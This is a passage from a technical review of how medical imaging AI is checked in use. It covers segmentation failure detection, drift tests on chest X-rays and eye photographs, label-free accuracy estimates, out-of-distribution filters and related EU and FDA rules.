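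That is a reasonable position given their data. When a network fails on most scans from elsewhere, rejecting all of them discards few usable outlines. The later benchmark partly supports them, since the Mahalanobis distance clearly beat the average entropy of a single network on COVID-19 scans (28.5% against 36.5%). But their study lacked a better way of using the network's uncertainty. All the methods they compared with averaged a value over every pixel, which Zenk and colleagues found to be among the worst options. Pairwise Dice with dropout, which needs only one trained network, reached 25.1% on almost the same data.

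### Measuring distance from a correct outline

A distance score can also find bad masks if it measures the mask instead of the scan. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues tested this on prostate and hippocampus MRI in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026). One of their scores takes simple measurements of each mask's shape, such as how round or flat it is, and calculates their Mahalanobis distance to the same measurements of the experts' masks of the training scans. Another draws the mask onto the scan in orange, passes the image through DINOv3, a foundation model trained on general images, and uses mainly the features from the area the mask covers.

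They also noticed a problem with the usual way of testing such scores. Average Dice at the five prostate test sites ranged from 0.18 to 0.89. If all the scans are ranked together, a detector can do well just by identifying which site a scan came from, even if it can't separate good masks from bad ones within any site. The team therefore also ranked the scans at each site separately and averaged the results. For the prostate, the table shows how many percentage points each score's AURC was above that of a perfect ranking.

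| Score | All sites in one ranking | Each site separately |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-image texture and brightness, simple distance | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| DINOv3, whole image | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| DINOv3, focused on the mask | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Shape of the mask | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Reverse classification accuracy | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Focusing the same foundation model on the mask cut the gap at individual sites by more than half. Drawing the mask onto the scan without focusing on that area did not help (7.7). Joham and colleagues conclude that whole-image features capture what a site's scans look like rather than whether the mask is correct.

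Reverse classification accuracy, from 2017, is an older way of estimating segmentation quality. In the version the team tested, a program aligns the new scan with each of a set of reference scans, transfers the model's mask to each reference scan, and calculates its Dice score against the expert's mask. The highest score is the estimate. If the mask fits none of the reference patients, it is probably wrong. The alignment can fail without anyone noticing, which is one reason the team looked for alternatives.

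Pairwise Dice had a gap of 3.7 at individual prostate sites, but with only 12 to 30 scans per site, its differences from the best distance scores are within the margin of error. It kept a small advantage on the hippocampus. The shape score is less likely to work for tumours or COVID-19 lesions, which have no typical shape to compare with.

### Cheaper ways to measure disagreement

Pairwise Dice has become a standard check. *OpenBrain* (2026), a collection of brain MRI scans with computer-generated labels, uses it as one of its quality measures. Its main drawback is that it requires training and running several networks, and recent work tries to get the same information with less computation. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) adds just one independently trained network to check the first, using the Dice score between their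 two masks.

Le and colleagues' safeguard needs only one network. It takes the network's internal features for a scan and replaces their averages and spreads, which partly reflect the scanner, with those of four training scans. The network redraws the tumour each time, and the safeguard measures how much the mask changes. The mask should change a lot if it depends more on the scan's appearance than on its content. Across four tests within and between two collections of brain tumour scans, this measure had an average failure AUROC of 0.873, compared with 0.872 for the disagreement between three networks. Combining it with entropy raised the average to 0.891, though the team chose the combination on the same data. In the largest test, with 357 scans from another collection, neither version beat the three networks.

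This method finds failures by checking whether a scan's mask would stay about the same if the scan's appearance shifted, rather than whether the scan is unfamiliar. When Le and colleagues trained a network to be insensitive to such shifts, its masks were not consistently better, and the safeguard became worse at finding the bad ones.

Disagreement between networks can also rise with little loss of accuracy. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), severe blurring of brain scans increased the disagreement between three networks by about 31%, while the Dice score fell only slightly. A disagreement threshold chosen on clear scans could then reject many usable masks, even if disagreement still ranked the masks correctly by quality.

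Severe shifts cause the opposite problem. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) used uncertainty to find wrong pixels within a mask. Under strong noise and blur, the Dice score fell from 0.764 to 0.186, but the AUROC for finding wrong pixels fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. Uncertainty still helped identify wrong pixels, but there were so many that sending the least certain pixels to a person removed only 25% of the errors, down from 46% on clean images.

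A good ranking also doesn't settle how much review is needed. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) points out that a hospital can't tell from quality scores how much of an image a reviewer should look at, or what share of the errors would remain unseen. To work that out, the hospital has to set a threshold using scans on which experts have drawn masks, which takes far longer than labelling a scan "benign" or "malignant".

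## Does an alarm about changed data mean that accuracy has fallen?

A hospital that chose its threshold using last year's images needs to know whether this year's images are still similar. Drift monitoring checks this on groups of images, because a change such as a doubling in the share of patients over 65 may not show in any single image.

### How a drift test works

The usual tool is a two-sample test, which checks whether two groups of images could plausibly come from the same distribution:

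1. Choose a reference window, such as 2,000 images like those used to validate the model.
2. Choose a current window, such as the latest 500 images.
3. Reduce each image to a short list of numbers. These can be the model's class probabilities or features from a neural network.
4. Calculate a test statistic, a single number for how much the two windows differ.
5. Pool the images, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculate the statistic. Repeat this, say, 999 times.
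6. Raise an alarm if fewer than 5% of the random splits differ as much as the real windows do.

One common statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a measure of similarity between two images, which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as the features move apart:

- MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the current window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

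If nothing has changed, two images from different windows are about as similar as two from the same window, so the total is close to zero.

For class probabilities, monitors often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test instead. It finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of one class's probability in the two windows. A model with ten classes needs ten tests, so each uses a stricter limit (0.5% instead of 5%) to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

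### A larger window makes the same shift significant

Suppose the average brightness of a hospital's X-rays rises by 0.05 standard deviations, and the hospital knows the old average precisely. With n images in the current window, the test statistic is on average:

- z = 0.05 × √n

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. An alarm usually requires a p-value below 0.05.

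| Images in the current window | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.0000006 |

The change in brightness is the same in all three rows, so its effect on accuracy is the same too. If the model's predictions don't depend on brightness, that effect is zero. A tiny p-value is strong evidence that the images have changed, but it doesn't measure how much the change affects accuracy.

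### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020, taken at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, and a classifier for 14 findings. For each comparison, the researchers drew 500 images from one period of about a month and 500 from a later period, then ran an MMD test on a combination of image features and the classifier's outputs.

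The test detected the start and end of the first wave, both with a delay. Although the data had clearly changed, the classifier's AUROC, which here measures how well it ranked X-rays with a finding above those without it, stayed about the same throughout.

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift in the data. Their result also suggests that a drift alarm can be an unreliable sign of whether performance has changed.

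The stable AUROC doesn't prove that the model was safe to use. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC didn't measure whether the model could recognize it. The average can also hide changes in the scores for individual findings. When the team increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, but some individual scores changed more. Those scores were very noisy, which makes them hard to monitor.

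The team then made artificial changes to the patient mix, using windows of 4,000 images. Replacing 5% of the current window with patients aged 18 to 35 set off an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. AUROC was fairly stable in most of these tests too. Window size mattered a lot. With 500 images, adding men never brought the p-value below 0.1, while with 4,000 it fell below 0.05 once the team had replaced 40% of the window. Collecting 4,000 chest X-rays may take a large radiology provider days and a small one months.

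### Eye photographs from different groups of patients

Even a large change in the patient population can have mixed effects on a model's performance. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy on a dataset of 130,486 retinal photographs. They then simulated a product that serves only part of the population on which its maker validated it.

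Their best test used a second network, trained to tell reference images from current ones. If the network does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the two groups must differ. The table shows how often this test detected each change when the network was trained on 1,000 images.

| What changed | 30 images tested | 100 images tested | 500 images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of other diseases | 85% | 100% | 100% |
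| Ethnicity | 63% | 84% | 93% |
| Image quality | 29% | 81% | 100% |
| Sex | 7% | 8% | 4% |

The easiest change to detect was towards patients with other diseases. The model's accuracy at deciding who needed referral was lower for these patients (90% against 94%), but it found 82% of those who needed referral, compared with 58% among other patients. An alarm about this shift would be bad news for accuracy and good news for sensitivity. (The published figures imply that far more of these patients needed referral, which explains how accuracy could fall while sensitivity rose.)

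The test needed 30,000 training images to detect a change in patients' sex 79% of the time. Yet the model's accuracy on referral was 94% for women and 93% for men, and its sensitivity was 66% for both. A company with enough data could therefore get a reliable alarm about a change that hardly affects accuracy or sensitivity.

Sensitivity did vary between ethnic groups, from 50% to 79%, although the lowest figure comes from a group with only 261 test images. Koch and colleagues cite these differences as a reason to monitor the patient mix. They did not test whether alarms tended to coincide with a loss of accuracy.

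### Which kind of shift?

An alarm is more useful if it shows what has changed. If a disease has become more common, recalibrating the model's probabilities may be enough. If the hospital has a new scanner, the same correction could make the probabilities much worse, and the team might need to adjust the images or retrain the model.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tried to tell these cases apart without labels. They used two tests. One compares the model's outputs. The other compares features from a network that learned to represent images without any diagnostic labels, so it has less reason to discard details that don't matter for the diagnosis. Their procedure is:

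1. Run both tests, and continue only if there is an alarm.
2. Use the model's probabilities to estimate how common each class now is.
3. Resample the reference images to match that estimate.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has disappeared, the cause is a prevalence shift.
5. If the difference remains, there is a covariate shift. Compare the outputs again too. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, both kinds of shift are present.

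The team tested this method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, creating shifts by changing the mix of real images. With 1,000 current images, the method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. With 500 chest X-rays or retinal photographs, or 250 mammography exams, it identified 89% of changes in scanner or image source.

On those 250 mammography exams, comparing outputs detected only 25% of scanner changes, while comparing features detected at least 80% with every trained network. Comparing outputs worked much better for prevalence shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues measured how often they identified the shift correctly, but not how much accuracy the model lost, and a correctly identified scanner change may not reduce accuracy.

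### An alarm about a change that cannot matter

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built a shift that could not affect the model's answers. The last layer of a typical classifier computes its logits from a list of features h using a matrix of weights W and a constant b:

- logits = Wh + b

A change δ in the features leaves the outputs the same if Wδ = 0, because W(h + δ) + b then equals Wh + b. The two chest X-ray classifiers had 1,024 features and only 18 outputs, so the features could move in more than a thousand independent directions without changing any output. In the same way, the colour cast in the earlier skin lesion example moved an image far from the training data without affecting the diagnosis.

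The team moved the features of 2,000 X-rays in such a direction, by three amounts for each of the two classifiers. A drift test on the features raised an alarm all six times. The outputs changed only by rounding error, and a test on them never raised an alarm.

They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as adding noise, blurring them or covering the centre. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. To see which signals could predict harm, the team measured how each one related to the rise in the Brier score, using one classifier and nine of the ten types of alteration. They used that relationship to predict the rise for the other classifier on the remaining type.

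| Signal | Average error in predicting the rise in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the average rise | 0.0148 |
| Change in average features | 0.0153 |
| MMD on features | 0.0164 |
| Change in average probabilities | 0.0068 |

The feature signals detected almost every alteration but were no better than a constant guess at predicting the harm. The change in average probabilities had less than half the constant guess's error. But when the team measured harm as a loss of AUROC, MMD on features had an error 43% below that of the constant guess, while the error for the change in average probabilities was 63% above it. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of harm it is worried about before choosing a signal.

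A feature test can also fail to raise an alarm when predictions get worse. On two further networks, Badea and colleagues shifted the logits by making the smallest change in features that would produce each shift. For the two larger shifts, the Brier score got worse and the output test raised an alarm every time, but the feature test never did.

The 30 alterations were computer-generated, and the first two classifiers had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the team's minimum of 0.75, so the ranking of signals may not hold elsewhere. The finding that features can change without affecting the outputs doesn't depend on the quality of the model, and it also appeared in two further networks that were above the minimum.

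### Testing for a rise in errors

If some correct diagnoses eventually become available, a hospital can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, replace the question "have the data changed?" with "has the error rate risen by more than we can tolerate?" Their test raises an alarm when:

- L_t > U + ε

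U is an upper bound on the error rate during validation, L_t is a lower bound on the error rate in use after t labelled cases, and ε is the tolerated increase. In one simulation, with 1,000 validation cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate, and ε was 5 points. If the measured error rate were 10%, U would be about 12.5%, and the alarm would sound only when L_t passed about 17.5%.

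The bounds also have to allow for repeated checks. An ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate is meant to be run once. Even if nothing changed, a hospital that ran one every week on fresh images would expect two or three false alarms a year, with a 93% chance of at least one. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often the hospital checks.

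In a test on handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did not consistently cause an alarm. Moving them did, although to a person this looks like the least harmful of the three changes. The alarm was right, because the network made many more mistakes on moved digits.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method that, on average, detects larger rises in errors sooner. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) continues this work with a method intended to detect harmful shifts quickly while limiting false alarms about harmless ones.

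### Networks that try to disagree

Without labels, one can check whether the training data determine the model's predictions on the new images. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) train new networks to match the deployed model's predictions on its training data and differ from them on the new images. They weight the two aims so that matching on one more training image counts for more than differing on every new image.

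Disagreeing on the new images is easier for a network if they differ from the training data, because if they resemble it, the network can't easily disagree on them without also getting familiar images wrong. The test, called the Detectron, compares how much disagreement the same procedure produces on the new images and on images of the familiar kind that the network hasn't seen.

On lymph node tissue from new hospitals, the method detected the shift 97% of the time with only ten images, compared with 42% for the best competing method. With 50 images, the rates were 100% and 89%. The drawback is the extra training, although the team can do the training runs on familiar images before the model goes into use.

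The Detectron is closer to a test for harm than MMD is, because it depends on how the model was trained. In an experiment on everyday pictures, the model tended to get wrong the images on which the networks disagreed first. Formally, though, the test rejects only the hypothesis that the two sets of images come from the same distribution, so an alarm doesn't prove that accuracy has changed. Ginsberg and colleagues also tested it only on shifts that lowered accuracy, so their results don't show how often it would raise an alarm about a harmless shift.

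### Estimating accuracy without labels

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the new accuracy. If a model's confidence is calibrated, its average confidence on new images equals its expected accuracy. But calibration often fails after a shift, as it did for the blood cell classifiers that Sharma and Tapadiva tested, where an estimate from average confidence could have been wrong by up to 35 percentage points.

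Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count images instead of averaging their confidence. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has two steps:

1. On labelled validation images, find the threshold t for which the share of images with confidence below t equals the model's error rate.
2. On new images, use the share with confidence below t as the estimated error rate.

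Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 validation images wrong, and its 100 least confident predictions are those with confidence below 0.72. If 180 of the next 1,000 images score below 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 82%. The method assumes only that the number of images below 0.72 still matches the number of errors, not that they are the same images. Across a range of shifts in everyday images and text, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

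### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can work for every kind of shift, because the new images show how common each kind of image is but not how often patients with that kind of image have the disease.

Take an invented model that reports disease whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. Among 1,000 validation patients, half have the disease. The shadow appears in 450 of the 500 sick patients and 150 of the 500 healthy ones, so the model is right 80% of the time. The next month, only 360 of 1,000 X-rays show a shadow. There are at least two possible explanations:

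| What stayed the same | Sick patients | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often sick and healthy patients have a shadow | 100 | 280 | 72% |
| How often a patient with or without a shadow is sick | 350 | 170 | 83% |

In the first case, the disease has become rarer, and most of the errors are false alarms. In the second, the mix of images has changed, but each kind of image is as likely to show the disease as before. The unlabelled X-rays are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only them must produce the same accuracy estimate for both. Averaging the model's calibrated confidence would give 83%, which is right only in the second case. If doctors had changed their definition of the disease, the accuracy could differ from that in either case.

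*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most methods assume the second case. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues developed one such method for tables of data rather than images, in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2025). It trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and gives more weight to old cases that look new. It then recalibrates the model on the weighted cases and uses the corrected probabilities to estimate performance. In tests on more than 900 combinations of census data and models, it gave the best estimates of accuracy and two other measures. However, Kivimäki warns in *Confidence-based monitoring* (2025) that it may fail if the relation between a case and its correct label changes.

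### How well do the estimates work in medicine?

*Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* compared methods for making such estimates on mammograms, skin photographs and tissue images after the hospital or scanner changed. More recent work tries to estimate sensitivity and other clinical measures, because a model can have high overall accuracy on a rare disease while missing most of the patients who have it. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) did this for chest X-rays by estimating how many predictions of each kind were right and wrong. Badea and colleagues report that this study also found changes in the data for which the estimates failed.

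Sensitivity is harder to estimate than accuracy, and one threshold for all classes may not be enough. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested estimates of sensitivity and precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. The average error was 40 percentage points using plain confidence and 17 using ATC. Fitting a separate ATC threshold for each class reduced it to 8.5 points, which is still a large error for a hospital deciding whether to switch a model off.

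A team that knows what change to expect can simulate it. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulated how chest X-rays might look if they came from another scanner or a patient of the other sex. The predicted changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional method. The rank correlation was only 0.49, which suggests that the method is better at separating large losses from small ones than at ordering similar ones. The effects of scanner changes were easier to predict than those of changes in patients. This approach is most useful before a planned change, such as buying a scanner, and can't help with a change that nobody thought to simulate.

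Badea and colleagues also trained a model to predict the error on each X-ray. It explained less than 10% of the variation in errors, and its average prediction estimated the rise in the Brier score no better than a constant guess did. They consider the model too weak to test the idea fairly.

### When labels arrive late

Kore and colleagues reply that a drift alarm can be useful without proving harm. A diagnosis may take weeks or months to confirm, and paying radiologists to label images continuously is expensive. A hospital can use an alarm to decide when to spend that money. If the hospital then has experts label 200 recent images and the model is wrong on 10% of them, the true error rate is probably within about four percentage points of 10%. A sample of that size can confirm or rule out a large loss of accuracy, but not a small one.

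Drift can also make a hospital's existing checks misleading. Kore and colleagues describe an audit whose sample no longer matches the patients. Suppose a clinic checks the model's results for 90 men and 10 women each month, and the model is wrong for 5% of men and 20% of women. The audit shows an error rate of 6.5%. If the clinic's patients change from 90% men to 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.5%, but an audit with the old sample will still show 6.5%. A drift alarm would be the first sign that the clinic needs a new sample. Labels that a program extracts from radiologists' reports can become inaccurate in a similar way if the reports change.

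This argument works only if an alarm leads to an investigation instead of an automatic shutdown. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that hospitals look for the cause before deciding whether to correct anything, and that they set alarm limits by weighing false alarms against delay. Badea and colleagues suggest checking the scanner settings and image processing when only the features have changed. They would require further evidence, such as a change in outputs or delayed labels, before a hospital recalibrates or withdraws the model.

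Wong and colleagues likewise prioritize shift detection for deciding whether to retrain a model, and abstention for deciding whether to refer a patient. A shift alarm must also come early enough to be useful as a warning. In Mississauga, it came after the first wave had begun, and a small hospital that needs months to fill its window might already have the confirmed diagnoses by the time the window is full.

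## When is flagging unfamiliar images the right goal?

There are reasons to flag unfamiliar images even though unfamiliarity is often a poor predictor of error. The simplest is that the model may have no correct answer to give, as with the knee X-ray sent to a chest X-ray model, so rejecting the image loses nothing useful.

### Images with no correct answer

Fewer unfamiliar images are like this than one might expect. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 OOD detectors on three medical classifiers. They sorted the unfamiliar images into three groups: covariate-shifted, near-OOD and far-OOD.

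| What the classifier identifies | Covariate-shifted | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in tumour tissue: dividing, a lookalike or neither | Other scanners | Other cancers, some of them in dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| Instruments in gallbladder surgery: one of six, or none | Surgical smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Brain MRI: normal or Alzheimer's disease | Another scanner or type of MRI | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | Hearts and abdomens |

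The surgical classifier can't correctly identify an instrument it never saw in training, because it has no label for it. But the cell classifier could be right about a dividing cell from another cancer, because the same label applies. The CT scans come from the same people as the MRI scans, so the diagnoses still apply.

Even some far-OOD images have a correct answer. Of the 1,000 images of bowel polyps, 990 show no surgical instrument, and "no instrument" is one of the classifier's classes. Gutbrod and colleagues found that the classifier was more confident in this answer on the polyp images than on familiar ones, and they treat this as a weakness of confidence scores. Under the failure label, however, the answer is correct for those 990 images, so a safeguard should accept it.

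A hospital would probably still want to reject the polyp images because the classifier was not made for them. That is a reason to check what kind of image has arrived, whether or not the model is wrong.

### Screening eye photographs

Such a check works best when the intended kind of image is easy to describe. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from VUNO, tested filters that had to accept fundus photographs (colour photographs of the back of the eye) and reject everything else, including X-rays, skin photographs and endoscopy images. VUNO sells software that reads fundus photographs.

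One filter takes 39 simple measurements, such as how round the visible area is and whether the corners are dark, and passes them to 100 decision trees. The other is a standard neural network. Both had an AUROC of 1.000 on the internal and external test images. At the lowest resolution, the trees classified 99.9% of the external images correctly and the network 99.7%.

The trees took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with 183 for the network. But loading the image and the model took up 173 of the network's 183 milliseconds. Without loading, the network took 10 milliseconds and the trees 16, so the trees may not be faster for a hospital that keeps the filter running.

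The accuracy figures also need careful reading. Only 597 of the 15,234 external images were fundus photographs, so a filter that rejected everything would have been 96% accurate. At full resolution, the trees misclassified about 180 external images despite ranking them almost perfectly, because the team had fixed the threshold in advance.

The task was also easier than detecting unforeseen kinds of image, since both filters trained on examples of unwanted images. The paper lists two image collections, one of skin photographs and one of endoscopy images, under both training and external data. These results show that a simple filter can reject kinds of image its developers expected.

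Even here, the team had to choose which images to treat as unwanted. They counted ultra-wide-field photographs and fluorescein angiograms (images taken with a fluorescent dye) as unwanted, although both show the retina. This rule is workable because the imaging technique determines the label, so two people would apply it the same way. Fundus photographs taken with a smartphone would be harder to classify, and the study may not have covered them.

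### Outside the validated range

A stronger argument for flagging unfamiliar images applies even when the model's answer is correct. A hospital relies on a model because a validation study measured its error rate on certain patients and machines. That error rate doesn't apply to an image outside those conditions, and a correct answer there may be luck. For example, some of the skin and ultrasound predictions that Anthony and Kamnitsas studied were right only while a ruler or annotation was visible.

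The argument also applies to failure detectors. If the developer chose a failure detector's threshold using familiar images, nobody knows what share of errors it will catch on unfamiliar images. A shift detector can warn that the failure detector is working under untested conditions.

It takes a fair number of cases to replace the missing validation. Suppose a hospital checks n images from a new scanner and finds no errors. The highest error rate e that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, satisfies (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so:

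- e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Images checked, all correct | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One correct answer on an image from the new scanner is almost no evidence that the model is reliable, but after 300 correct answers the hospital has little reason to keep deferring that scanner's images, even though the training data still contains none of them. The argument therefore supports flagging images from outside the conditions in which the model was validated, rather than those from outside the training distribution. If a developer trains a model at one hospital and validates it at another, a perfect out-of-distribution detector would reject every image from the second hospital, where the evidence for the model is strongest.

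A hospital may not need an OOD detector to check for validated conditions. Anthony and colleagues point out that a file's technical information can reveal a new device or site, but not ink on a patient's skin. The hospital could compare the scanner named in the file with a list of validated scanners, and use an image-based detector only for changes the file doesn't record.

### Labels that can be set in advance

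Outlier labels also take less work to produce. A failure label requires a correct diagnosis and applies to only one model. The developers of the fundus filters could label every image by its source, without a diagnosis and before choosing a model to protect.

Models may also change more often in future. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans for updating AI devices already on the market. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that a manufacturer with such a plan doesn't need a new marketing application for each change the plan covers.

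Confirmed diagnoses are the expensive part of failure labels, and they can be reused when a model is updated. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 images with confirmed diagnoses. The old model got 80 of them wrong. The new one gets 60 wrong, including 45 that the old one also missed. The failure label has changed for 50 images, but the hospital can find them by running the new model and comparing its answers with the existing diagnoses. Outlier labels save money mainly because they don't require diagnoses at all.

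Outlier labels can also change with an update. If the developer retrains the model on images from a new scanner, those images stop being outliers. A detector that uses the model's internal features also needs refitting, because retraining changes those features. A separate filter, like the one for fundus photographs, can stay as it is if the model is still intended for the same kind of image.

Sometimes there are no labels showing whether a classifier failed. Jaeger and colleagues accept using outlier labels instead for anomaly detection, where nobody has defined a classification task and the data may have no class labels.

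### When confidence rises on unfamiliar images

The remaining argument is that confidence scores can fail on the images that differ most from the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues found, for example, that when the surgical classifier identified an instrument as a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images but 94% on video of robotic surgery in pigs.

The table shows the OOD AUROC of two scores on each group of unfamiliar images.

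| Classifier and score | Covariate-shifted | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, highest class probability | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Cells, Mahalanobis distance | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Surgery, highest class probability | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Surgery, Mahalanobis distance | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Brain, highest class probability | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Brain, Mahalanobis distance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

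The Mahalanobis distance did better than the class probability in all nine comparisons. The class probability was often worse than guessing, so a hospital that relied on it alone would let most of these unfamiliar images through.

This is a good reason to want a shift detector, but it doesn't guarantee that one will work. The Mahalanobis distance performed close to guessing on images of bowel polyps and eye surgery, which a person would reject at a glance. The best method overall combined Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network and averaged 0.96 on near-OOD images, but it used examples of unfamiliar images to set each layer's weight. It also did much worse on a different tumour type when the scanner and laboratory were the same as in training, so it seems to depend heavily on detecting how the image was made.

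The table also can't show how many errors either score would have caught. The class probability did poorly on the surgical far-OOD images partly because the model had high confidence that polyp images contained no instrument, which is usually true. In the benchmarks that did count errors, distance scores did better mainly on new classes unrelated to the original task.

### Does a new scanner count as unfamiliar?

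Benchmarks differ in how they treat covariate-shifted images. One version of OpenOOD, an earlier benchmark for everyday photographs, groups them with the familiar images, so a detector should accept both. Gutbrod and colleagues instead test whether detectors can tell the two apart. They argue that medical training data are often scarce or private, which makes it hard to build a model that works on every scanner. Detecting the shift may then be more useful than trying to make the model robust to it.

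Merging the groups usually brings the test closer to failure detection, but only if the model is right on more than half of the shifted images. If it is right on a share *a* of them, labelling them all "accept" matches the failure label on a share *a*, and labelling them all "flag" matches it on 1 − *a*. Oh and colleagues' breast tumour classifier was right on about 67% of corrupted images, so "accept" would be the wrong label for about a third of them and "flag" for about two thirds. A detector would still score better on the merged test by accepting the third that the classifier got wrong.

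The smoky surgical images show why one label can't suit a whole group. With medium smoke, the instrument is still clearly visible, and the smoke often covers only the background. Gutbrod and colleagues define heavy smoke as smoke that makes the instrument hard to distinguish, so there is good reason to expect the classifier to fail.

Expected errors influenced some of the team's labels. T2-weighted MRI and CT scans differ from the T1-weighted MRI scans in the training data, but switching to either type of scan doesn't change a patient's diagnosis. The team called the T2-weighted scans covariate-shifted and the CT scans near-OOD. They expected features learned from MRI to work poorly on CT because it shows the shrinkage of brain tissue less clearly. They generally call a change of this kind near-OOD if it is large enough to make unreliable predictions likely.

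That rule brings the outlier label closer to the failure label, but it relies on a judgment about a typical model instead of measuring the actual one. Since the CT scans have diagnoses, researchers could run the classifier on them and count its errors. The main results report the classifiers' performance only on familiar images, so they don't show whether rejecting the shifted ones would prevent errors or discard good predictions.

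The difference matters most at a new site, where a perfect detector of covariate shift could defer every image even if the model still works well. Shift detection also misses errors on familiar images, and these errors can be common. On scans like those it was trained on, the brain classifier had an F1 score of only 74%, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

### What regulators ask for

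Anthony and colleagues cite recent US and EU guidance as showing that systems need to handle out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A system can do that by flagging the image or by reading it correctly, and the EU's main legal text doesn't specify which.

The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state a system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. It also calls for systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to do this. A filter that sends unfamiliar images to a clinician could be part of such a plan, but so could a failure detector. Article 8 says that compliance must take account of the system's intended purpose, which gives some support to checking whether an image falls within that purpose.

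These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a political agreement in May 2026 settled that AI-enabled devices can fall under the high-risk rules. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. By October, only the quality management standard had appeared among the supporting technical standards, so manufacturers have little official detail on how to demonstrate resilience.

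The AI Act's scope for medical devices could still change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows limits on specific AI Act requirements where product laws already give equivalent protection. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, describes a December 2025 Commission proposal under which the Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

Monitoring after sale is a more explicit requirement than input checks. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains how the AI Act fits with the existing medical device rules. NSF's summary, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), says that manufacturers of high-risk devices must follow both sets of rules, and lists human oversight and post-market monitoring among the requirements the Act adds. reuschlaw's *Interplay between MDR/IVDR and AIA in AI-assisted medical devices (MDAI)* says that monitoring plans must also cover how the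 AI interacts with other systems.

The FDA similarly considers a product's whole life. Its January 2025 draft guidance makes recommendations for designing, developing, deploying and maintaining AI-enabled devices (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The draft also covers managing devices after they reach the market, according to Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance For AI-Enabled Medical Device Developers*. In an agenda, the FDA puts the final version on its B-list of planned guidance.

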